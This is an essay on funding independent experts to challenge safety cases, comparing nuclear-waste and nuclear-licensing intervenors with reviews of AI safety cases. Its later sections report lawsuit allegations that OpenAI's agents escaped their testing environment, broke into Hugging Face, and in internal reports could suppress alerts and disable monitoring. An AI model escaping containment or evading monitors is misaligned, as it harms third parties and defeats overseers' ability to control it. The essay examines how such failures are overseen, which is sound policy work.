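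SKB, which belongs to Sweden's nuclear power companies, wants to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them about 500 metres down at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. The plan relies heavily on the view that copper hardly corrodes in water without oxygen. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher in Stockholm, published experiments suggesting that copper does corrode in such water. He and his colleagues published further results in 2007, and other researchers disputed them.

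Swedish environmental groups founded an office called MKG in 2004 to examine the plan. The Nuclear Waste Fund, which the nuclear industry pays for, funded MKG from 2005 to January 2017, and the state budget funded it after that. By MKG's account, this support covered almost everything it did. It was based in Gothenburg and had two or three employees.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, SSM, distributed the money and checked how MKG spent it. By law, the fund could pay only for work on the siting of waste facilities. MKG concedes that a strict reading would have limited its work considerably, but SSM did not insist on one. This was generous, since SSM was also reviewing the repository and MKG could criticise its conclusions. A regulator less tolerant of criticism could have used the same clause to stop funding its critics.

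In January 2018 the government received two pieces of advice. SSM recommended approval. The Land and Environment Court said that the government should not approve the repository unless SKB could show that the canisters would last, and it listed several ways in which the copper might fail. Milkas, another environmental group in the case, celebrated in a press release that the Nuclear Heritage Network published as *The Swedish environmental movements won!*

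The challengers' argument had succeeded in court, but the court's opinion only advised the government. SKB submitted more evidence about copper, and on 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository, in MKG's words, "despite outstanding copper corrosion issues". The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision in May 2023. The environmental court granted a permit with conditions in October 2024, and MKG and a local nature conservation group appealed the following month.

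MKG probably contributed by pressing the objection through more than a decade of consultations and hearings, which is hard for a scientist with another job to do. Its funded experts did not discover the problem, since Hultquist published his first results eighteen years before MKG existed. University researchers also put their doubts to the court themselves. The court might have reached the same opinion without MKG, but everyone else could have dropped the matter more easily.

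The government approved the repository despite the objection, but the objection led SKB to produce evidence it had not supplied before. That improved the safety case whether or not the critics were right about copper. It would be unfair to judge the funding by whether MKG got the decision it wanted, because the government was right to approve the canisters if they are sound.

The funding ended before the disputes were settled. SSM's *Informationsblad om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle* (2021) put state support for 2022 at no more than 3 million kronor. In July of that year, the Swedish government (2022) published a proposal to let the industry's fee pay for environmental groups again. But a new government took office after that autumn's election, and its bill, *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023), increased what the fee would cover for local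 councils. Berginger's Green Party motion, *med anledning av prop. 2023/24:41*, asked parliament to include environmental groups as well, but the defence committee recommended rejecting it.

MKG closed its office and lost its last employees on 31 December 2023 (MKG, 2023). The court granted the permit ten months later, and MKG had to carry on with volunteers.

### A permanent team in New Mexico

The US Department of Energy planned a repository in salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico, for waste from making nuclear weapons. From 1978 it also paid for the Environmental Evaluation Group, a team of scientists who reviewed the project on the state's behalf and published their findings. Congress later moved the group to New Mexico Tech, a state university.

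A permanent team can get to know one safety case over decades, and it doesn't have to apply for money each time the developer revises a document. But this one still depended on funding from the department whose work it reviewed, and it closed in 2004 when that funding ended. The repository, which had been taking waste since 1999, stayed in operation. In 2014 a drum burst underground and released radiation. Nobody can say whether the group would have spotted the danger.

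Even reviewers inside the government can be removed quickly. In January 2025 the White House emailed members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal panel of scientists, telling them to resign within two days or be dismissed (Camacho and Doyle, 2025, *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel. Now what?*). An AI fund meant to support criticism of powerful companies should hold several years' money in advance, so that nobody can end a review by cancelling the next year's budget.

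### How much of an AI safety case could $50,000 cover?

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If a suitable expert costs $15,000 a month, including overheads, the review would cost $60,000, which is $10,000 more than a full Superfund grant.

| Cost of one expert per month | Cost of four person-months | Time that $50,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 5 months |
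| $15,000 | $60,000 | 3.3 months |
| $30,000 | $120,000 | 1.7 months |

The grant covers the whole review only if the expert costs $12,500 a month or less. Experts who could work for an AI company can often earn far more than that, so the grant would mostly suit academics and people willing to take a pay cut. If the community's own $12,500 contribution came in cash, it would cover the shortfall for an expert who charges $15,000 a month. Volunteer hours would help only if the volunteers could do some of the expert's work. For example, a hospital's microbiologist might be better than any AI researcher at judging whether a written laboratory plan would work.

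This money would buy a critique of the published documents, with one round of comments, but not much new evidence. In the pathogen example, an expert could show in an afternoon that the developer had tested too few novices, but the grant wouldn't cover a much larger study.

A fund could get more from its money by paying in stages. Many of the doubts about DeepMind's case came up when the reviewers first read it alone. Two weeks of an expert's time would cost $7,500 at the middle rate, so $50,000 could pay for a first reading of six safety cases, with $5,000 left over. The fund could then offer larger grants for the one or two cases that looked weakest. A quick reading would miss some serious flaws, but that seems better than reviewing one case thoroughly and ignoring the other five.

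Time may be a bigger problem than money. Superfund's two application periods take 60 days before EPA begins to choose a recipient. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover new models for only four months, so the same application process would take up half that time. A Superfund cleanup can last for years and can be delayed until its critics are ready. An AI fund would have to approve groups and experts in advance and release the money on the day the developer publishes its case.

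### What would carry over to AI?

The easiest feature to copy is the challenger's right to choose its own expert. Superfund and Canada both allow this, and neither restricts the choice to an official list. The funder can check that the expert is qualified and has no serious conflict of interest without deciding which questions to ask.

New York's fee would also work well for AI safety cases. A developer could pay a fixed sum into a fund each time it files a safety case for a major release. At $15,000 a month, a fee of $250,000 would pay for four reviews the size of the one that DeepMind's case received. An independent board like Michigan's could award the money, paying most of it as the work proceeds and the rest when it receives a competent report. The board should judge the report on its care and relevance, regardless of whether the developer or the regulator agrees with it. Any money left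 over should stay in the fund for the next case.

Superfund's ban on groups that take money or services from a polluter would be harder to apply to AI. Researchers often use free credits from the AI companies they study, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know most about the models. Requiring applicants to declare such help, and letting the fund buy the credits instead, would probably be enough.

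The ban on new data should be dropped. Drilling a well is expensive, and people may reasonably argue about who should pay for it, but asking a public model a few hundred questions costs very little and might settle whether its safeguards work. A grant that paid an expert to read about the safeguards but not to test them would save almost nothing.

Superfund defines the people affected as those who live near a polluted site, and a notice in the local newspaper will reach a good share of them. An AI model has no such site. If it helped someone start an epidemic, the victims could be anywhere, and most of them would never have used the model. If each model got only one grant, hospitals, schools and banks would have to compete for the same $50,000, though they worry about different things.

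A fund could offer one grant for each serious risk in the safety case, so that the hospital competes only with others worried about pathogens. It could also borrow Canada's category of people with useful information, which doesn't depend on where they live. That would favour professionals, who are better at explaining on a form why their information is useful. The fund would need to help other applicants with the form, or it would end up paying the same few organisations, as several American states have found.

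Challengers' experts also need a decision-maker who has to consider their evidence. A utility commission must decide whether to raise prices and base its decision on the evidence in the case, including the intervenors'. Canada's nuclear commissioners hold a hearing before they grant a major licence. For many AI releases, the only decision-makers work for the developer. The hospital's expert could write an excellent report and have no one to send it to except the company that wrote the safety case.

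## How does help with a safety case differ from help in an adversarial hearing?

The argument for giving challengers their own experts comes from settings where someone has to listen to the challengers, such as criminal trials and nuclear licensing hearings. Few AI safety cases have to go through a similar process, so parts of the argument don't apply to them.

### Why courts need experts on both sides

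In an adversarial hearing, each party chooses its own evidence and attacks the other's, and a neutral judge or jury decides from what they present. Judges rarely know enough to notice that a metallurgist has used the wrong test, so they rely on the other side to notice. If the other side can't afford a metallurgist, the mistake goes unchallenged, and the decision is worse for everyone it affects, not only the party that lost.

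Glen Burton Ake stood trial in Oklahoma for killing a couple and wounding their two children in 1979. His only defence was insanity. State psychiatrists had examined him, but none had assessed whether he was sane at the time of the killings, and the judge refused to pay for a psychiatrist to do so. The jury convicted him without hearing expert evidence on that question. At sentencing, the prosecution relied on the state psychiatrists' opinion that he was dangerous. Ake had no expert to rebut this, and he received a death sentence.

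The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) by eight votes to one. It held that if a poor defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help prepare and present his defence. The defendant can't choose the psychiatrist. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, thought that a defendant should get an independent evaluation but not a consultant for his side, in effect an external reviewer instead of a party's expert. The court avoided settling that point when it came up again in 2017.

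*Ake* is only an analogy for AI challengers, because it is based on what a state owes someone whose life or liberty it wants to take away. A closer match is *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976), an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter* about groups that wanted to contest decisions by American regulators. In a complicated proceeding, a group's lawyers could cost more than $100,000 and its expert witnesses $40,000 or $50,000 (roughly $230,000 to $290,000 in today's money). The article dealt mainly with nuclear power, where the companies could afford these costs but most of their critics could not.

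The nuclear industry and its allies objected that intervenors had contributed little of value, that Congress had already made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for public safety, and that paying intervenors would cause expensive delays. Some preferred a public counsel, an official who argues on the public's behalf, because this would make hearings less polarised.

The article's replies vary in quality. To show that intervenors contribute, it quotes an NRC appeal panel's remark that they were the first to raise many of the substantial safety issues that came before licensing boards. The panel had no reason to favor intervenors, but its remark doesn't show how many interventions were a waste of time. The article responds to the concern about delay by claiming that a thorough hearing before construction would "arguably" mean fewer lawsuits afterwards, which is plausible but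 only a prediction. It also argues that a public counsel would not press the public's various interests as vigorously as the groups themselves.

Partisanship is a harder objection to answer. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was smaller on a scale that left less room for judgement. Experts hired by opposite sides of an AI dispute would probably agree about how many novices took part in a study, but might well disagree about whether a risk is "moderately plausible".

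The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought the adversarial method could settle scientific disputes too. In 1967 he proposed what became known as the "science court". Scientists would argue each side and cross-examine one another before judges from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the answer. The judges would publish findings of fact and leave policy to elected politicians.

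Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy so cleanly. Calling something "safe enough", for example, requires a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and choosing which harms to measure is also a policy judgement. Critics also worried that cross-examination would reward skilful debaters and that an official verdict would discourage scientists from reopening the question.

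Nobody has set up a full science court, but the US Food and Drug Administration came close in 1980, when three neutral scientists from outside the agency heard arguments about the sweetener aspartame. They rejected the claim that it would cause brain damage, but recommended against approval until more animal tests had ruled out brain tumours. This was a partial victory for the critics, but the scientists' advice was not binding, and the head of the agency approved aspartame the following year.

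### How a challenger gets into a nuclear licensing hearing

Hearings at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are a good comparison because they involve a technical safety argument and a company seeking permission to proceed. A challenger ordinarily has 60 days from the public notice of a hearing to file a petition, according to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* (last updated February 2026).

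The petition has to establish standing, meaning that the decision could affect the petitioner's property, finances or other interests. It also has to contain at least one admissible contention, a specific dispute of law or fact. The petitioner must explain the basis of the contention, support it with facts or expert opinion, cite sources, and show a genuine disagreement with the applicant that matters to the outcome.

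The contention "The reactor might be dangerous" would fail. A hospital downstream would have a better chance if it argued that the flood study leaves out the worst flood on record, and that the hospital's own hydrologist calculates that the water would reach the backup generators. Someone who has worked out a precise defeater has little left to do to write a contention.

A petitioner who is accepted into the hearing becomes a party and can present evidence, but only on the contentions the presiding officer has admitted. Anyone else may, at most, make a statement.

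A licensing board normally has three members, one qualified to run the proceedings and two with technical qualifications, according to Dean Hansell's 1982 guide for challengers, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*. In practice, these were usually a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. The NRC's own staff review the application and normally take part in the hearing as a party. The board is therefore better informed than Ake's jury, but challengers can still help it by raising points that neither the company nor the staff want to raise.

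As of 1982, the NRC had never refused a licence for a power plant. Two years later a board refused one for the Byron plant in Illinois, but the plant got its licence after further hearings. Hansell advised anyone hoping to stop a plant to be cautious about intervening, especially because the courts usually deferred to the commission on technical questions.

He thought intervention was more useful for improving the review. NRC staff who expected cross-examination did more careful work. At the Browns Ferry plant, a fire had started in the room beneath the controls where the cables come together. The utility had claimed that a second such room served as a backup, but intervenors brought out that the plans had only one. In Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let a plant discharge radioactive material three miles upstream of the water intake for a large Tulsa suburb.

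People still disagreed about what caused the delays. A Department of Energy task force blamed vague contentions, excessive cross-examination and NRC staff who helped intervenors write their contentions. A congressional study blamed construction problems, difficulty raising money and mistakes by the utilities. Hansell sided with the intervenors but admitted that proceedings could last several years.

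### Can the NRC pay a challenger's expert?

In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably could have paid intervenors. The Comptroller General, who rules on how American agencies may spend their money, advised that it could pay those who were too poor to take part, if it needed them to represent an opposing view adequately. The commission decided later that year not to. Congress then removed the option through Section 502 of the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act of 1993, which bars the use of money from that act, or from later energy and water appropriations acts, to pay intervenors in the proceedings they fund, including the NRC's.

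Senator Ed Markey's *NRC Office of Public Engagement and Participation Act of 2025* (2025) would override section 502 and create an Intervenor Trust Fund. The fund would cover reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses if the challenger would probably make a substantial contribution and would otherwise face significant financial hardship from taking part. The challenger could apply for money when it petitions to intervene, and the outcome of the case would not affect payment. This would spare challengers the uncertainty that some utility intervenors face.

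Under the bill, a challenger could get a grant in advance only after the board has admitted it as a party. But to be admitted, it needs a contention backed by facts or expert opinion, so somebody has to hire an expert, such as a hydrologist, before the money arrives. The bill would create an office to give the public technical guidance on writing contentions, which might help if the office employs the right specialists. An AI fund that paid for a short first reading of the safety case would avoid this problem.

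The bill also gives the panel that supplies the licensing judges a large part in deciding who gets paid. A challenger might hesitate to criticise judges who control its expert's fees, so it would be better for a separate board to make those decisions.

### How is an AI safety case different?

| | US nuclear licensing hearing | AI safety case before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | A licensing board | Usually the developer's own review process |
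| Right to be heard | Anyone with standing and an admissible contention | Usually none for outsiders |
| Access to evidence | The application, and documents the parties must disclose | What the developer publishes or shares under contract |
| Who decides | The board, with appeal to the commissioners | Usually the developer's managers or directors |
| Burden of proof | On the applicant, once the board admits a contention | On the developer, if the decision-maker accepts that rule |
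| Speed of change | Significant changes need a licence amendment | A developer can replace a model within months |
| Secrecy | Mostly public, with restrictions on sensitive material | Much of the evidence is confidential |
| Expert's role | To support one party's position | Usually to judge the case or help improve it |

The biggest difference is that a licensing board decides the outcome of a hearing, while a developer decides whether its own safety case is good enough. The board has to rule on an admitted contention, so a good expert may correct a mistake that would otherwise remain in the ruling. The developer doesn't have to rule on a challenger's objection, and the challenger cannot appeal. Paying for an expert can still be worthwhile, but the benefit comes from influencing public opinion, a regulator elsewhere, or a developer that wants to do better.

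The European AI Office is closer to the nuclear model because it can restrict an AI model, but an affected hospital can't join its proceedings as a party.

The NRC's procedure is too slow to repeat for every new model, because the developer would probably have withdrawn the model by the time a board ruled. But developers reuse arguments from one model to the next. Google DeepMind relied on much the same inability argument for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a hearing on whether severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness could have been useful even if it had taken a year. Its findings would apply to each new model until the developer changed the argument, so reviewers would need to check only the evidence about the particular model before its release.

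Some courts already have a procedure for handling secret evidence. In certain British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the affected person, but generally can't discuss that evidence with that person afterwards. An AI regulator could use technical experts in the same way. The hospital's microbiologist would brief the special expert before the expert saw the developer's files, and the expert would then argue the hospital's side in private. This would give the hospital more than a published summary does, but it's a poor substitute for letting the hospital's own expert see the evidence, because the microbiologist couldn't suggest a reply to something she hadn't been told about.

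### Should a reviewer help the developer or oppose it?

Many people who review AI safety cases favour a cooperative exchange in which the reviewer asks questions, the developer answers, and the safety case improves. METR's work with Anthropic is good evidence for this view, because METR's questions led Anthropic to recheck how it had trained its models and correct its own report. In a lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers might have let the first answer stand until somebody proved it wrong.

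Any company has reason to be more open with a reviewer who can't fine it, as OpenAI's conduct also suggests. OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, and California sued it the same day. In the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively.

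Cooperation can also make a reviewer too comfortable. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE had left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified, and QinetiQ had signed off the work without checking it properly.

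Nancy Leveson, whose approach the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case followed, thinks the usual aim of a safety case makes this kind of failure more likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to stop once they have enough. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe. Her advice applies to anyone analysing a system, including the developer's own engineers, and doesn't require a separate opponent.

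Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. The people responsible for the aircraft would still write a single document. In a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues use the same term for something more adversarial. They suggest that regulators consider the developer's argument that a system is safe alongside an opposing risk case, which argues that it is dangerous.

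A counter-case needs to show only that the developer's evidence doesn't justify the decision, while an opposing risk case has to show that the system is dangerous. An opponent that must always argue that the system is dangerous will sometimes have to argue for something false. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence about automated research was inadequate but that the risk was very low. An opponent told to write a risk case would have had to dispute the correct finding that the risk was very low, or at least leave it out. It would be better to let the opponent choose which case to make, and to let it report that it found no serious objection.

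It also matters whether the opponent believes its own argument. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people had more original ideas after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing someone told to play devil's advocate. If that applies to safety reviews, a colleague assigned to write the dissent report, as OpenAI's guidelines require, may be less useful than a hospital's expert who is actually worried about pathogens.

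Both approaches work less well when the developer makes the final decision. A cooperative reviewer can't insist on any changes, so the developer can fix the easy problems, call the difficult ones "areas for future work", and release the model. The reviewer's help then makes the safety case look much better and a weak decision more persuasive.

An opponent in a hearing can try to persuade a judge, but an opponent of a safety case would have only the developer's managers to persuade. They would be reading an attack on their own company's argument, often with a release date approaching. The opponent would also struggle to get access, since a developer that can choose its reviewers has little reason to invite one whose job is to argue against it. At most, it might get a right to publish, and even that would depend on the contract.

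A regulator that decides on the release can have most of the benefits of both kinds of help. The developer and reviewer could begin by exchanging questions and corrections in private. The developer would then freeze the safety case, and an expert who had played no part in fixing it would write the opposing argument. The regulator would read both documents, along with the developer's reply. This would take longer than a review by one team, perhaps by two or three weeks if the expert had early access to the documents. Without a regulator, a developer could follow the same steps and publish the opposing argument with its own reply, so outsiders could see which objections it had failed to answer.

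### When AI disputes do reach a court

The July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face has put some of these questions before a judge. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

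The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

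California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), to make it give up any profits from the practices in dispute. It is also asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders could affect OpenAI much more than these penalties. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The court might count many more violations, for example if it treated each misleading statement as a separate one.

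In a lawsuit of this kind, the burden of proof moves to the challenger. The writer of a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas California has to show that OpenAI probably broke the law. A finding that OpenAI's evidence was too weak would be a good objection to a safety case, but on its own it might not prove a public nuisance. The same finding could be very useful for the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If OpenAI told people that it constantly oversaw its tests, the state's expert would need to show only that the oversight was less than the company had described.

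In September Florida also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Such an order would come closest to supplying the decision-maker that most safety cases lack. The judge would have to name the independent party and the standard it should apply, and the order might have no force outside Florida (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*). The motion was still pending on 12 November, when a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

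The nonprofits have to establish standing, much as they would at the NRC. They claim that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs may well succeed. The nonprofits would then have to prove their case without an attorney general's staff or subpoena powers, although as parties to a lawsuit they could ask the court to make the companies produce documents.

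### What could experts do in California's case?

A party's expert could help California before the trial by telling its lawyers what to ask for. An expert would know to request the testing environment's network logs, the monitors' alerts from the weeks before the attack, and the messages of whoever received those alerts. A request for "all documents about safety" would invite months of argument. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that the state was asking the company additional questions about cybersecurity incidents weeks before it sued. The Attorney General's office complains that its detailed questions remain unanswered, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A judge can order a company to answer, which no embedded assessor can do.

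The expert could also steer the state away from a weak argument. In its complaint, the state criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models while experimenting with them, but tests of a model's abilities often require this. Removing the safeguards was reckless only if OpenAI hadn't contained the models well enough, so the state's expert would do better to concentrate on containment and monitoring. OpenAI's expert would probably argue that other leading developers had similar failures and that nobody knew how to prevent them all. The state's expert could answer by identifying precautions that were cheap and well known in July 2026, if there were any.

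If the two experts disagreed about what the logs showed, the judge could appoint a third. California's Evidence Code allows this at either party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The appointed expert investigates, reports and testifies. Both sides can question the expert, and the judge decides how the parties split the fee. The parties can still call their own experts.

American judges rarely use this power, but it has worked in very technical disputes. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported about two years later that the evidence did not support a link. Two years would be far too long for a decision about releasing a model, though it may be acceptable for a lawsuit about past events.

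A court-appointed expert in the OpenAI case would be most useful for answering narrow questions, such as how many of the 80 or so incidents involved somebody else's computers, how many set off an alert, who saw the alerts, and how long those people took to stop the agents. The judge would then decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. This is roughly the division of labour that Kantrowitz wanted, and it is easier to maintain for events in a log than for a forecast about a future model.

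Finding someone suitable would be difficult. METR's investigators already know a lot about the attack, but OpenAI gave them access, and their main contact there was one of the employees it later dismissed, so the investigators may be more useful as witnesses. A university specialist in computer security, with help from someone who has tested AI agents, would probably be a better choice.

These disputes may become more common. CalMatters reports that the emergency shutdown power proposed in California's November report would apply when a developer refuses to contain its system. Such a developer would presumably contest a shutdown order, so the state would need experts who could defend their findings under cross-examination at very short notice.

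Lawsuits may also make developers less candid with reviewers. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Florida's motion quotes warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist and from a member of its board. Other developers will have noticed that an honest list of defeaters can later be used against them in court, and their lawyers may advise them to disclose fewer.

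American aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, while letting lawyers use the facts that investigators gathered. Legislators could treat AI reviews similarly by protecting what a developer and its reviewer write to each other while they look for flaws in a safety case, but not the logs, test results and incident records they discuss. California would lose some damaging quotations under such a rule, but its experts could still use the evidence they need most.
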